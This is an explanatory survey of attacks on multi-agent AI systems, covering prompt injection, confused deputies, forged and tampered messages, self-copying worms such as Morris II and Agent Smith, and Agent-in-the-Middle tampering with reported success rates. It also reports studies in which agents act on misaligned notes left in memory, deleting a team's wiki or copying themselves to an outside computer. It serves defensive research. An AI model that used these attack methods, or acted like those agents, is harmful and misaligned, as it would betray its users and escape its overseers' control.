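# Attacks on systems of several AI agents: forged messages, impersonated supervisors, confused deputies and induced collusion

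## How systems of several AI agents exchange messages

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages to complete it. People use such systems to research questions on the web, write and run software, and pass work between products from different companies. An attacker can reach such a system through the web pages and files its agents open, the messages they exchange, and the protocols that agents with different owners use to find each other. Much of the security research on these systems focuses on whether several agents are easier to attack than a single model doing the same work and, if so, which feature of the system causes this.

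An agent is a language model that can take actions through tools such as search, email or code execution. The model reads the task, picks a tool and fills in the tool's inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model has an answer. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, also require an agent to plan over several steps and keep a memory that changes with the results of earlier actions, which rules out an ordinary chatbot.

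*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as one agent if a single model instance runs the whole loop, even if it has a dozen tools and criticises its own drafts. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as having several agents when at least two participants have separate addresses and the output of one can affect the other. Both participants may run on the same underlying model.

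### Reasons to split a task

Some tasks are split among agents because the agents have different owners. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, give the example of a trip, for which a traveller's agent has to deal with the agents of hotel and train companies. Other tasks are split to improve performance, and Kim and colleagues tested when this works. They ran 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, giving a single agent and a team the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team under a supervisor (the agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and decides what happens next) raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several workers could search filings and news at the same time. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to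 70%. A single agent could craft an object in three turns, while a team used one member to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

That experiment used models from 2025, and its results suggest that stronger models gain less from working in teams. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. The losses arose because a team has to compress the history of its work into messages, while a single agent keeps all of it in one place. This matters for security too, because the receiver can't check information that a message leaves out, such as where a sentence originally came from.

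### Layouts and links

In the most common layout, a supervisor directs several workers, who report back to it and never talk to each other. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe a version in which the supervisor also keeps a task ledger, a written record of plan and progress that it consults at every step. They contrast both with a fixed rotation, in which agents take turns in an order the designer set in advance. In all three layouts, each agent sees part of the history of what the others have done.

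A group chat has no hierarchy. Agents post to a message bus, which may be a queue, a chat or a message board, and any agent on the bus can read the others' posts. In a tree, one agent calls another as if it were a tool, and that agent may call others. The caller sends a request and gets text back, and it doesn't need to be told how many agents helped produce it. Real systems mix these forms, for example by giving a supervisor's workers a few direct links to each other.

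Triedman and colleagues treat such a system as a directed graph, with agents as points and connections as arrows. Direction matters because an attacker can tamper separately with a supervisor's order to a worker and the worker's report back. In a star of n agents, counting the supervisor, each of the n−1 workers has one link from the supervisor and one back, which makes 2(n−1) links. If every agent can write to every other, each of the n agents has n−1 possible receivers, which makes n(n−1) links. Five agents therefore have 8 links in a star and 20 if all can talk to each other; ten agents have 18 and 90. A tree has as many links as a star of the same size, since every agent except the top one has exactly one caller. A group chat counts as n(n−1) links, even though each agent has only one connection to the bus, because any post can reach every reader.

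These figures count possible entry points and do not measure risk. The formula gives every link equal weight, although a link to an agent that can run code matters more than a link to one that can only summarise. It also omits outside input, such as the user's request and the pages a worker opens. Kim and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved, and likewise found that fewer links did not mean less error amplification. Their layout with the fewest links, in which isolated workers hand their results to a component that merely joins them together, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a supervisor. Both factors measure extra work and were estimated from execution logs. The layouts differed much less in how many tasks failed, with failure rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Still, cutting links did not by itself contain errors.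 Yang and colleagues also conclude that interaction between agents does not always make a system less secure. They add that a change of layout usually alters shared memory, authority and oversight at the same time, so its effects are hard to attribute to the layout alone.

### One request, message by message

A hypothetical system with three agents, a supervisor and two workers, illustrates the messages that agents exchange. The supervisor has no tools of its own. One worker, the reader, opens web pages and files. The other, the executor, sends email and runs code. A user asks the system to compare a supplier's current prices with last month's invoice and email the difference to the accounts office.

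| | From and to | Content | How the receiver treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User to supervisor | The request | As an instruction |
| 2 | Supervisor to reader | Open the supplier's price page | As an instruction |
| 3 | Web page to reader | The text of the page | As material to read |
| 4 | Reader to supervisor | The prices; a note that the page loaded | Prices as material, note as a signal to go on |
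| 5 | Supervisor to reader | Open the invoice file | As an instruction |
| 6 | Reader to supervisor | An error: no such file, but one with a similar name in another folder | As grounds for a new plan |
| 7 | Supervisor to reader | Open the file in the other folder | As an instruction |
| 8 | Invoice file to reader | The text of the invoice | As material to read |
| 9 | Reader to supervisor | The invoice lines; a note that the file opened | Lines as material, note as a signal to go on |
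| 10 | Supervisor to executor | Work out the difference from these figures and email it to accounts | As an instruction, figures included |
| 11 | Executor to supervisor | The difference; confirmation that the email went out | As a signal that the work is complete |
| 12 | Supervisor to user | The answer | As the result |

These messages carry two kinds of content, which Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data is the substance that agents return, here the prices and the invoice lines. Metadata is the information that steers the work, such as plans, status reports, error messages and progress notes. Message 6 contains only metadata, and it changed what the system did. The user never mentioned the other folder, but the supervisor sent the reader there because a worker suggested it in an error report. This flexibility makes such systems useful when a file has moved.

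The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents, defines separate event types for status changes and for artifacts, the outputs that a task produces. But a status event can carry free text along with its code for "working" or "completed". If the receiving software passes that text to a language model, it enters the same input stream as everything else the model processes.

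### Planted instructions and lost origins

A language model receives both its instructions and the content it works on as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker writes part of the prompt, and indirect if the attacker plants the text in content that the model will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a database record. The victim of a successful indirect injection is usually the agent's user, whereas in jailbreaking the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its safety rules.

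Suppose someone adds a line to the supplier's page telling any AI system that reads it to send the invoice to an outside address. If the firm used one agent with every tool, the line would reach a model that can send email. In the three-agent system, it reaches the reader, which can't send email. For the attack to work, the reader has to pass the request on, the supervisor has to adopt it, and the executor has to carry it out. Whether the two additional models make the attack harder depends on how much each trusts the agent before it.

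In security engineering, a trust boundary separates components that accept each other's messages by default from everything else. Here it encloses the three agents and leaves the web page outside. The invoice is harder to place, since it sits on the firm's own disk but the supplier wrote it. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that existing security frameworks assume such a boundary and a predictable order of execution, and that multi-agent systems have neither. Their claim fits a supervisor that rewrites its plan after every report, but it goes too far for a fixed rotation, whose order is known in advance.

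Message 10 shows how untrusted text can become trusted. Its figures came from the supplier's page, but the executor sees only a message from its own supervisor. The text has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. Yang and colleagues observe that every exchange in such a chain may be valid on its own while the whole becomes unsafe, because a summary or handover dropped the origin or purpose that a later decision needed. This does no harm when the text is a list of prices, but a planted command would also become trusted because one agent passed it to another as part of an instruction. The executor would then be what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

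### The protocols between agents and tools

Designers of a small system can write their own code to carry messages, but systems that connect products from many companies rely on shared standards. Two of these standards recur throughout the research on attacks.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, governs how an agent uses tools and data sources. The application that runs the model is the host. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists three things a server can offer: resources (data to read), prompts (templates) and tools (functions to call). In the invented system, the reader might reach the firm's files through one MCP server and a web browser through another. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs and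 should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces these boundaries. Much therefore depends on the host, which also brings together the outputs of all the servers. The July 2026 version made each request self-contained, so no session has to stay open. The release announcement put downloads of the protocol's main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

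The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) governs how one agent delegates work to another. Google announced it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support it, and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file in which an agent states its name, skills, address and accepted credentials. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is what the task produced. The agent that delegates work, called the client, sees the remote agent's card and the progress of the task, but not its model, memory, tools or plan. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", and the client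 writes as the "user", so a remote agent may receive a program's request under the same label as a person's.

### Where an attacker can stand

The attacker with the least access can only plant content for an agent to read later. Triedman and colleagues assume this kind of attacker in their experiments, where every agent is honest and the attacker controls a web page or a file. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for leaks of private data inside multi-agent systems, classes this attacker as weak and counts poisoned responses from outside services among the attacker's methods. Against the three-agent system, the attacker edits the supplier's page, and the attack succeeds only if the reader opens the page and the effect survives two handovers.

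An attacker who has broken into the message queue, or into the software that routes messages, can read, delete, change or add to what passes between supervisor and executor without going through the reader agent. Hossain and colleagues point out that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, and that agents often recognise one another by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, both of which an attacker can imitate. Signatures would let the executor detect an order altered in transit, but they would not protect against planted content, because the supervisor would write and sign the tainted order itself.

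An attacker can also control a member agent outright. *AgentLeak* treats this as a strong attacker position and attributes it to compromised tools, malicious software dependencies and insiders. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) adds another source, agents that untrusted third parties develop or provide. An attacker who controls the reader agent can invent an invoice and report it under that agent's valid identity. The false report goes to the supervisor in a star layout and to all participants in a group chat.

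In the remaining position, the attacker builds a counterfeit outside agent, publishes a description of it and waits for someone else's supervisor to choose it. If the firm later lets its supervisor look for an outside agent to obtain freight quotes, a fraudulent one can collect any details sent with the task and return whatever response the attacker wants. Once selected, the agent goes from being an ordinary external service to having much of the reach of a member, and under A2A the client cannot inspect its internal workings.

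Yang and colleagues classify attackers' positions slightly differently. They include the hostile user, who already has the right to give orders, and warn that position alone does not determine what an attacker can do. For example, two attackers who each control one worker may differ in whether they can access shared memory, routing or credentials. A lone agent can also face planted content, a fake tool or a tampered connection. But only a system of several agents has fellow agents and channels between them, so adding agents adds places to attack from. Measurements are needed to tell whether attacks then succeed more often.

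The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and it depends on what counts as reaching it. Triedman and colleagues tested attacks meant to make a system run hostile code. They altered the code-running agent so that it wrote a unique string to a file when it would have run that code, and they counted the strings. They ran every variant ten times, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely, since five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 24% and 76%. Their main figures for each model and framework pool 60 runs, covering two wordings of the user's request and three versions of the attack. They also recorded how often the same systems completed harmless versions of the task, because an attack placed on a page can fail simply because the agent cannot open the page. A high success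 rate shows that an attack works on a system with several agents, but not that it works because there are several. To test that, Yang and colleagues ask for a second run with the connection between the agents removed.

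## 1988 to 2024: the confused deputy, forged messages and prompts that copy themselves

Misused authority and false messages were security problems long before language models existed. By the late 1980s computer scientists had remedies for both, but those remedies depend on assumptions that hold less reliably for AI agents.

### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. The incident involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run. Any customer could run the compiler and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

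The engineers had also set the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. It wrote these to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file for writing, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

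The identity check worked as its designers intended, since the compiler had made the request and was allowed to write there. Checking the customer's identity instead would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, which it had to do during the same run for every customer. Hardy also considers checks inside the compiler and rejects them. The compiler couldn't refuse to write output to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send it there. It couldn't refuse to write to SYSX either, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. A rule against the billing file alone would have left every other sensitive file exposed.

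According to Hardy, the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and couldn't tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. That would have stopped this attack, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

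### Permissions that travel with the request

Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and gives its holder permission to use it. In this design, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and each customer supplies another for the file that should receive the debugging output. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to supply. Knowing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the everyday example of a file descriptor, the handle a program uses for a file that is already open.

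In the three-agent system that compares a supplier's prices with an invoice, the executor could receive a capability to send one email to the accounts office. If the supplier's page contained a planted instruction to send the invoice elsewhere, the attack would fail even if all three agents tried to comply, because none of them could email another address. The capability would not stop the page from supplying false prices. It also has to exist before the agents read anything from outside, which is difficult when the right recipient depends on what they find.

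### False messages and false participants

Capabilities limit what a request can do, but a receiver also needs to know whether a message is genuine. Attackers have four classical methods. Spoofing means sending a message under someone else's name, such as an order to the executor that appears to come from the supervisor. Tampering means altering a genuine message in transit, for example by changing a figure. Replay means recording a genuine message and sending it again, so that the accounts office gets the same payment request twice. Dropping means preventing delivery, so that a supervisor never learns that a file was missing.

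Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described what a system needs to rule out these methods. Fixed lines between computers, or signatures, prevent impersonation. Signatures also expose tampering, because an attacker can't produce a valid one for the altered text. A replayed message still has a valid signature, so the system needs sequence numbers to counter replay. To detect a dropped message, it needs a time limit for the message's arrival and clocks that roughly agree.

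Their main result concerns a harder case, in which the messages arrive intact but some participants lie. A commanding general sends an order to lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they follow the order the commander sent.

Three generals can't meet these conditions if one is a traitor and messages carry no signatures. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey any order directly from the commander. A treacherous commander can therefore send "attack" to one and "retreat" to the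 other, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still hold two true values against one false. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three values, so they reach the same decision. In general, tolerating f traitors without signatures takes at least 3f+1 participants. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reduction. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The number of messages grows quickly, from 9 among four generals tolerating one traitor to 156 among seven tolerating two.

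If signatures cannot be forged, the loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. A lieutenant who sees two conflicting orders, both signed by the commander, knows that the commander is lying. Signing is therefore an obvious proposal for messages between agents. But even a perfect solution guarantees only that all loyal participants use the same input. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may still supply meaningless values. If a supplier's page contains a false price, four honest agents can all agree on that price.

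### Commands mixed with data, and failures that come together

Hardy's compiler ran a fixed program that treated the name of the billing file as data, so the customer could redirect the compiler's output but couldn't change its task. A language model has no such fixed program, so a planted instruction can give it a new task.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two attempts to do something similar for language models. One separates instructions from data in the model's input, and the other trains the model to rank its developer's instructions above text from elsewhere. Both reduce the confusion, but they depend on how a trained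 model tends to behave, so neither gives the guarantee that a database does.

Agents also fit poorly with the assumption that participants fail independently. The 3f+1 bound holds even if the traitors plot together, but an engineer has to choose f, and a small f is safe only if several failures at once are unlikely. Suppose each of four participants fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together about 0.06% of the time, so planning for one traitor is reasonable. If all four share the same weakness and always fail together, the figure is 1%, about 17 times as high, and no honest participant is left when it happens. Agents that run on the same model are closer to the second case, because a text that misleads one of them may well mislead the rest.

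### Morris II: a worm made of text

In 2024 several teams exploited both weaknesses with prompts that make a model copy them into its output. Cohen and colleagues named theirs Morris II, after the Morris worm, a program that spread between computers on the Internet in 1988. They targeted an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It stores past emails, finds those most similar to the current message, and gives them to the model as background for a reply.

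The attacker sends an email whose text has three parts: a jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and an instruction to do some harm, such as listing private details from other emails. The assistant stores this email. When someone else later writes to the same user, the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background, and the model follows its instructions. The reply contains the private details and a copy of the attacker's text. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle can start again. In the paper's notation, this is G(w‖x‖y) → payload‖x, where G is the model, x is the self-copying text, w and y are the text around it, and ‖ means "followed by".

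The first experiment tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 emails from one researcher's account. The worm spread best when the assistant retrieved 20 to 30 emails. With 5 to 15, Gemini Pro copied the prompt and leaked data every time it read the attacker's email, but the assistant retrieved that email for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. With 35 to 50, the assistant retrieved it at least 65% of the time, but the model then followed the prompt in no more than 30% of cases.

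A later, larger test used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 100 emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, the worm was retrieved, copied itself and leaked data in about 20% of replies, or one new infection for every five emails. Retrieval depended heavily on the harmless text that opened the attacker's email. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the stored mail, the worm was included 77.1% of the time if the opening was about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it was a generic greeting. An attacker can therefore target an organisation by writing about it in the opening.

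Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees, always including it among the retrieved emails. The worm copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step, but the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied it most faithfully, with a success rate of around 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped to 64%. In this test, using a newer and more capable model did not stop the worm. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and found it still worked.

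The team did all of this in a laboratory, on an email program it had built. The copied prompt appeared in plain text, so anyone who read a draft before sending it would probably have noticed. The stolen details went to the user's correspondents, not to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the work establishes that such a worm is feasible, but does not report one spreading through public email. Literal copying also makes the worm easy to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks for similarities between a model's input and its output. It caught every worm in their main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless traffic.

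Morris II needs an assistant that stores incoming mail. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) applied the idea to a multi-agent system, where malicious instructions can spread through the agents' direct messages to each other. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) says this turns a local weakness into a failure of the whole system. In the three-agent example, an ordinary planted instruction is lost if the reader leaves it out of its report. A self-copying one also tells the reader to include it, and then tells the supervisor to pass it on to the executor. The attack then spreads through the same handovers that might have filtered it out. Later work on hijacking a supervisor through its workers' reports showed that attackers don't always need literal copying.

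### Agent Smith: an epidemic among chatting agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an image instead of text to attack a simulated group of up to a million agents. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images, and kept an album of recent pictures. In every round, the software paired the agents at random, with one as questioner and the other as answerer. The questioner chose a picture from its album and asked about it, and the picture then went into the answerer's album. The attacker altered a picture very slightly so that agents would tend to choose it and produce a particular harmful sentence whenever they saw it.

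The team described the spread with an equation from the study of infectious diseases. Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner when asking a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. Then

c(next round) = (1 − γ)c + βc(1 − c)/2.

The first term is the share of agents that remain carriers. In the second, c(1 − c) is the chance that a carrying questioner meets a clean answerer, and it is divided by two because N agents hold only N/2 conversations. When c is very small, it grows by a fraction of about β/2 − γ each round, so the picture spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. If it spreads, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

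With 1,000 agents, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the picture spreads because β is greater than 2γ, which is 0.2. If 10 agents carry it, the next round adds about 4 carriers and removes 1, leaving 13. Growth stops at 750 carriers, when each round adds 75 and removes 75. In the smooth version of the equation that the team solved, one initial carrier becomes 500 after about 24 rounds. With a million agents, reaching half of them takes about 47 rounds, so a system a thousand times larger takes about twice as long. A defence that raised γ to 0.4, or cut β to 0.2, would make the infection die out.

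In a simulation of 256 agents, 23% had produced the harmful sentence at least once by round 8, about 94% by round 16 and more than 99% by round 24. An attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round can reach at most 32 agents in 32 rounds. Ordinary written instructions to spread the content, whether typed or placed in a picture, infected none of these agents. Shorter albums slowed the spread, as the equation predicts. In one configuration, it took about 17 rounds for 90% of agents to be producing the sentence at the same time when albums held ten pictures, and about 23 rounds when they held two.

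The million-agent run, in which almost every agent was compromised within 32 rounds, began with the picture already in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By the team's equation, starting from a single album would have added at least 14 rounds. The agents also had no task or supervisor and met at random, conditions in which an attack spreads most easily. Gu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when an agent produced a chosen sentence, a weaker test than whether it carried out a harmful action.

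In their experiment with mixed models, half the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, another model that reads images, and almost all of both kinds became infected. The team had designed the picture to work on both. The result shows that an attacker who knows which models a system uses can prepare a single input for all of them, so mixing models doesn't guarantee that agents fail independently. It doesn't show that a weakness in one model automatically carries over to another.

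### Self-spreading text on newer models

Coding agents have given self-copying prompts new ways to spread. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, where programmers store and share code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports a worm that spread between different agent frameworks in practical use, through files that agents load, without any human action. The worms in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) differ because an AI system itself breaks into computers over a network, whereas in Morris II and its successors the model mainly passes the text along.

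*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would adopt an idea and pass it on through persuasion alone. The researchers prompted one of six coding agents on a shared project to hold a belief and spread it, using prompts that another model had refined over many generations. That agent could only send direct messages. An agent counted as infected if its own memory file contained a clear argument for the belief at the end. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely.

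The layout of the team made a large difference. When the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who had to persuade the others, few agents adopted the belief. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions stopped almost all transmission. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Their results also show the limits of the simple epidemic model, since β depends on the model, the message and the agents' instructions, and an extra handover can stop the spread.

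An instruction can also spread over time, from one agent to a later one that reads its notes. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied this without an outside attacker in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They gave an agent an unwanted goal that it lacked the means to achieve, and a memory that outlasted the session. A new agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated task then read that memory in a session where it could act on the goal. In one scenario, the first agent came to regard a team's wiki folder as a security threat but had only read access. The second agent had permission to delete files because its user had asked it to save some code changes. It found the first agent's note and deleted the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

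The team ran 20 such scenarios on 11 models but pooled results from only ten of the models, because a provider's safety filters blocked most scenarios for Claude Fable 5. When the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, the later agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only values, with no goal and no instruction to save anything, the rate was 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The behaviour never occurred without the misaligned prompt. The researchers had used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use.

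In eight tests where unrelated sessions kept adding to the memory, five notes remained almost fully effective after 100 sessions. The other three, which concerned the most harmful actions, lost their effect, and in two of those cases a later agent recognised the note as suspicious. Notes written by one model also worked on another. In a scenario where an agent copies itself to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on an earlier session's note in one run out of eight when that session also used GPT-5.6 Sol, and in five out of eight when it used the weaker GPT-5 Mini. In many such pairings, the stronger model's rate was low because it seldom wrote the note, but it readily obeyed one that was already there.

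Das and colleagues compared two defences on 156 pairings of scenario and model. Without any protection, the goal passed from the first agent to the later one in 71% of runs. Having a second model screen each note before storage cut this to 34%, and the screening model did worst with notes that read like routine office policy. Removing the memory tool cut it to 11%, but the first agents still wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and the attempt usually failed only because the later agent never opened the file.

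A record of provenance would not have exposed these notes either, because they came from the system's own agent in an authorised session. The agent that deleted the wiki was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used permission that came with its user's task to serve a goal from elsewhere. Das and colleagues suggest checking whether the current task justifies each action at the moment the agent takes it. Hardy's capabilities would achieve much the same in the wiki case, since an agent saving code changes does not need permission to delete an unrelated folder.

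## From February 2025: reading, altering and forging messages in transit

The self-copying prompts of 2024 reached agents as content they read while working. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an attacker who controls only the channel that carries messages to one of the agents, and not any agent, web page or file. The attack's name, Agent-in-the-Middle, echoes the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly relays and alters messages between two parties who believe they are in direct contact.

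### Agent-in-the-Middle

The attacker chooses a victim agent and can read and change everything the other agents send to it. The attacker knows the system's task, but not its layout or models. They can't touch messages between the other agents, or those agents' tools and databases.

In each round of the attack, the attacker's software intercepts the messages on their way to the victim and passes them to a second language model outside the system, whose prompt states the attacker's goal. This model also receives the instruction it wrote in the previous round and uses the new messages to assess how far that instruction advanced the goal. It then writes another instruction that fits the victim's role, and the software delivers it. In the paper's notation, I(t) = A(I(t−1), M(t), G), where A is the attacker's model, I its instruction, M the intercepted messages and G the goal. The victim responds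 as if the instruction were genuine, and its reply reaches the other agents unaltered.

In the three-agent example, this attacker might control the link into the supervisor. The reader would report the true prices, but the supervisor would receive a different message and send the executor a genuine order based on it.

He and colleagues set the attack two kinds of goal. One was denial of service, in which the system refuses every task. The other was a specific wrong behaviour. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of subject knowledge, the system had to shift its answer by four letters, for example from B to F. On the programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, it had to add a function that scans the names of the user's files and folders. The experiments used GPT-4o and two frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen and Camel. With AutoGen, the attack success rates were:

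| Layout | Wrong letter, biology questions | Added function, HumanEval | Added function, MBPP | Refusal, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Tree of six | 40.7% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| Three agents, all linked | 43.9% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Four agents, random links | 51.5% | 82.6% | 76.8% | 89.2% |

Results with Camel were similar, ranging from 48.7% to 98.5% for the specific behaviours. Agents that could discuss the task often objected to an answer labelled F, but they rarely objected to an extra function in a program that still worked. Agents in a chain had no discussion, and the last agent received messages only from the victim.

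The layouts also differed in size and in how the system reached an answer, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the links. With three fully linked agents on AutoGen, attacking the third speaker instead of the second raised the success rate on biology questions from 43.9% to 95.3%. Tone also affected the success rate, which in the same layout was 13.6% with the mildest instructions and 43.9% with instructions that included evidence, claims of expertise and demands for compliance.

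He and colleagues then attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies. MetaGPT passes work down a chain without checking it, and the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim agent and the benchmark. In ChatDev, the attack succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and programmer agents, but never through the chief executive and chief product officer agents. ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase, which made it hard to introduce an instruction about code before the coding phase.

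None of these experiments compared a multi-agent system with a single agent. An attacker who could rewrite a single agent's tool outputs would have similar power over it.

### How an attacker gets into the channel

Many multi-agent systems don't send messages over a network. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* that agents in frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages through function calls or between programs on one machine. An attacker who can alter those messages has usually already broken into the computer. When agents communicate over a network, TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, stops an outsider with access to the connection from reading or changing the messages.

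*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes a more plausible position for the attacker. Systems that span several organisations often send messages through a gateway or message broker. This intermediary legitimately ends the encrypted connection and forwards the message over a new one, so it has the message in plain text in between. Agent-in-the-Middle is therefore mainly a threat from a dishonest or compromised intermediary.

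Lun and colleagues also rebuilt the attack from its published description because no official code was available. Using Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, they reached a 100% success rate on both programming benchmarks in all four AutoGen layouts. On MMLU questions with Camel, the rate ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% depending on the layout, with no consistent trend as the structure grew more complex. A MetaGPT system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 90% of HumanEval tasks and 100% of MBPP tasks. They regard the exact rates as indicative only. The attack clearly carries over to newer models, but the ranking of layouts does not.

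Their defence sends each finished message over several routes. With five routes, three carry the message and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if the hashes from at least three routes match. An attacker who controls two routes can alter the text and recompute the hash, but the altered hash is outnumbered three to two. In tests, the attack never succeeded with two compromised routes and always succeeded with three, as expected from the three-route threshold.

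As in the Byzantine generals problem, the vote helps only if the routes fail independently. Five routes through one provider offer no protection against that provider, but five routes split two, two and one among three providers survive the loss of any one provider. All the routes in the experiment shared a single backend, so it could not test whether real providers fail independently. Lun and colleagues also tried using a language model to judge each message. This stopped nearly all attacks in the AutoGen and Camel tests, but it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs and multiplied token use by 35 in the MetaGPT system.

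### MAST: small changes over many rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle does little to disguise its messages. For example, it may tell an agent that a biology question is too risky to answer, which a monitor can easily notice. Yan and colleagues built MAST (multi-round adaptive stealthy tampering) to be harder to notice. Their attacker controls some of the links, watches the system for a long time and spreads the attack over several rounds of conversation.

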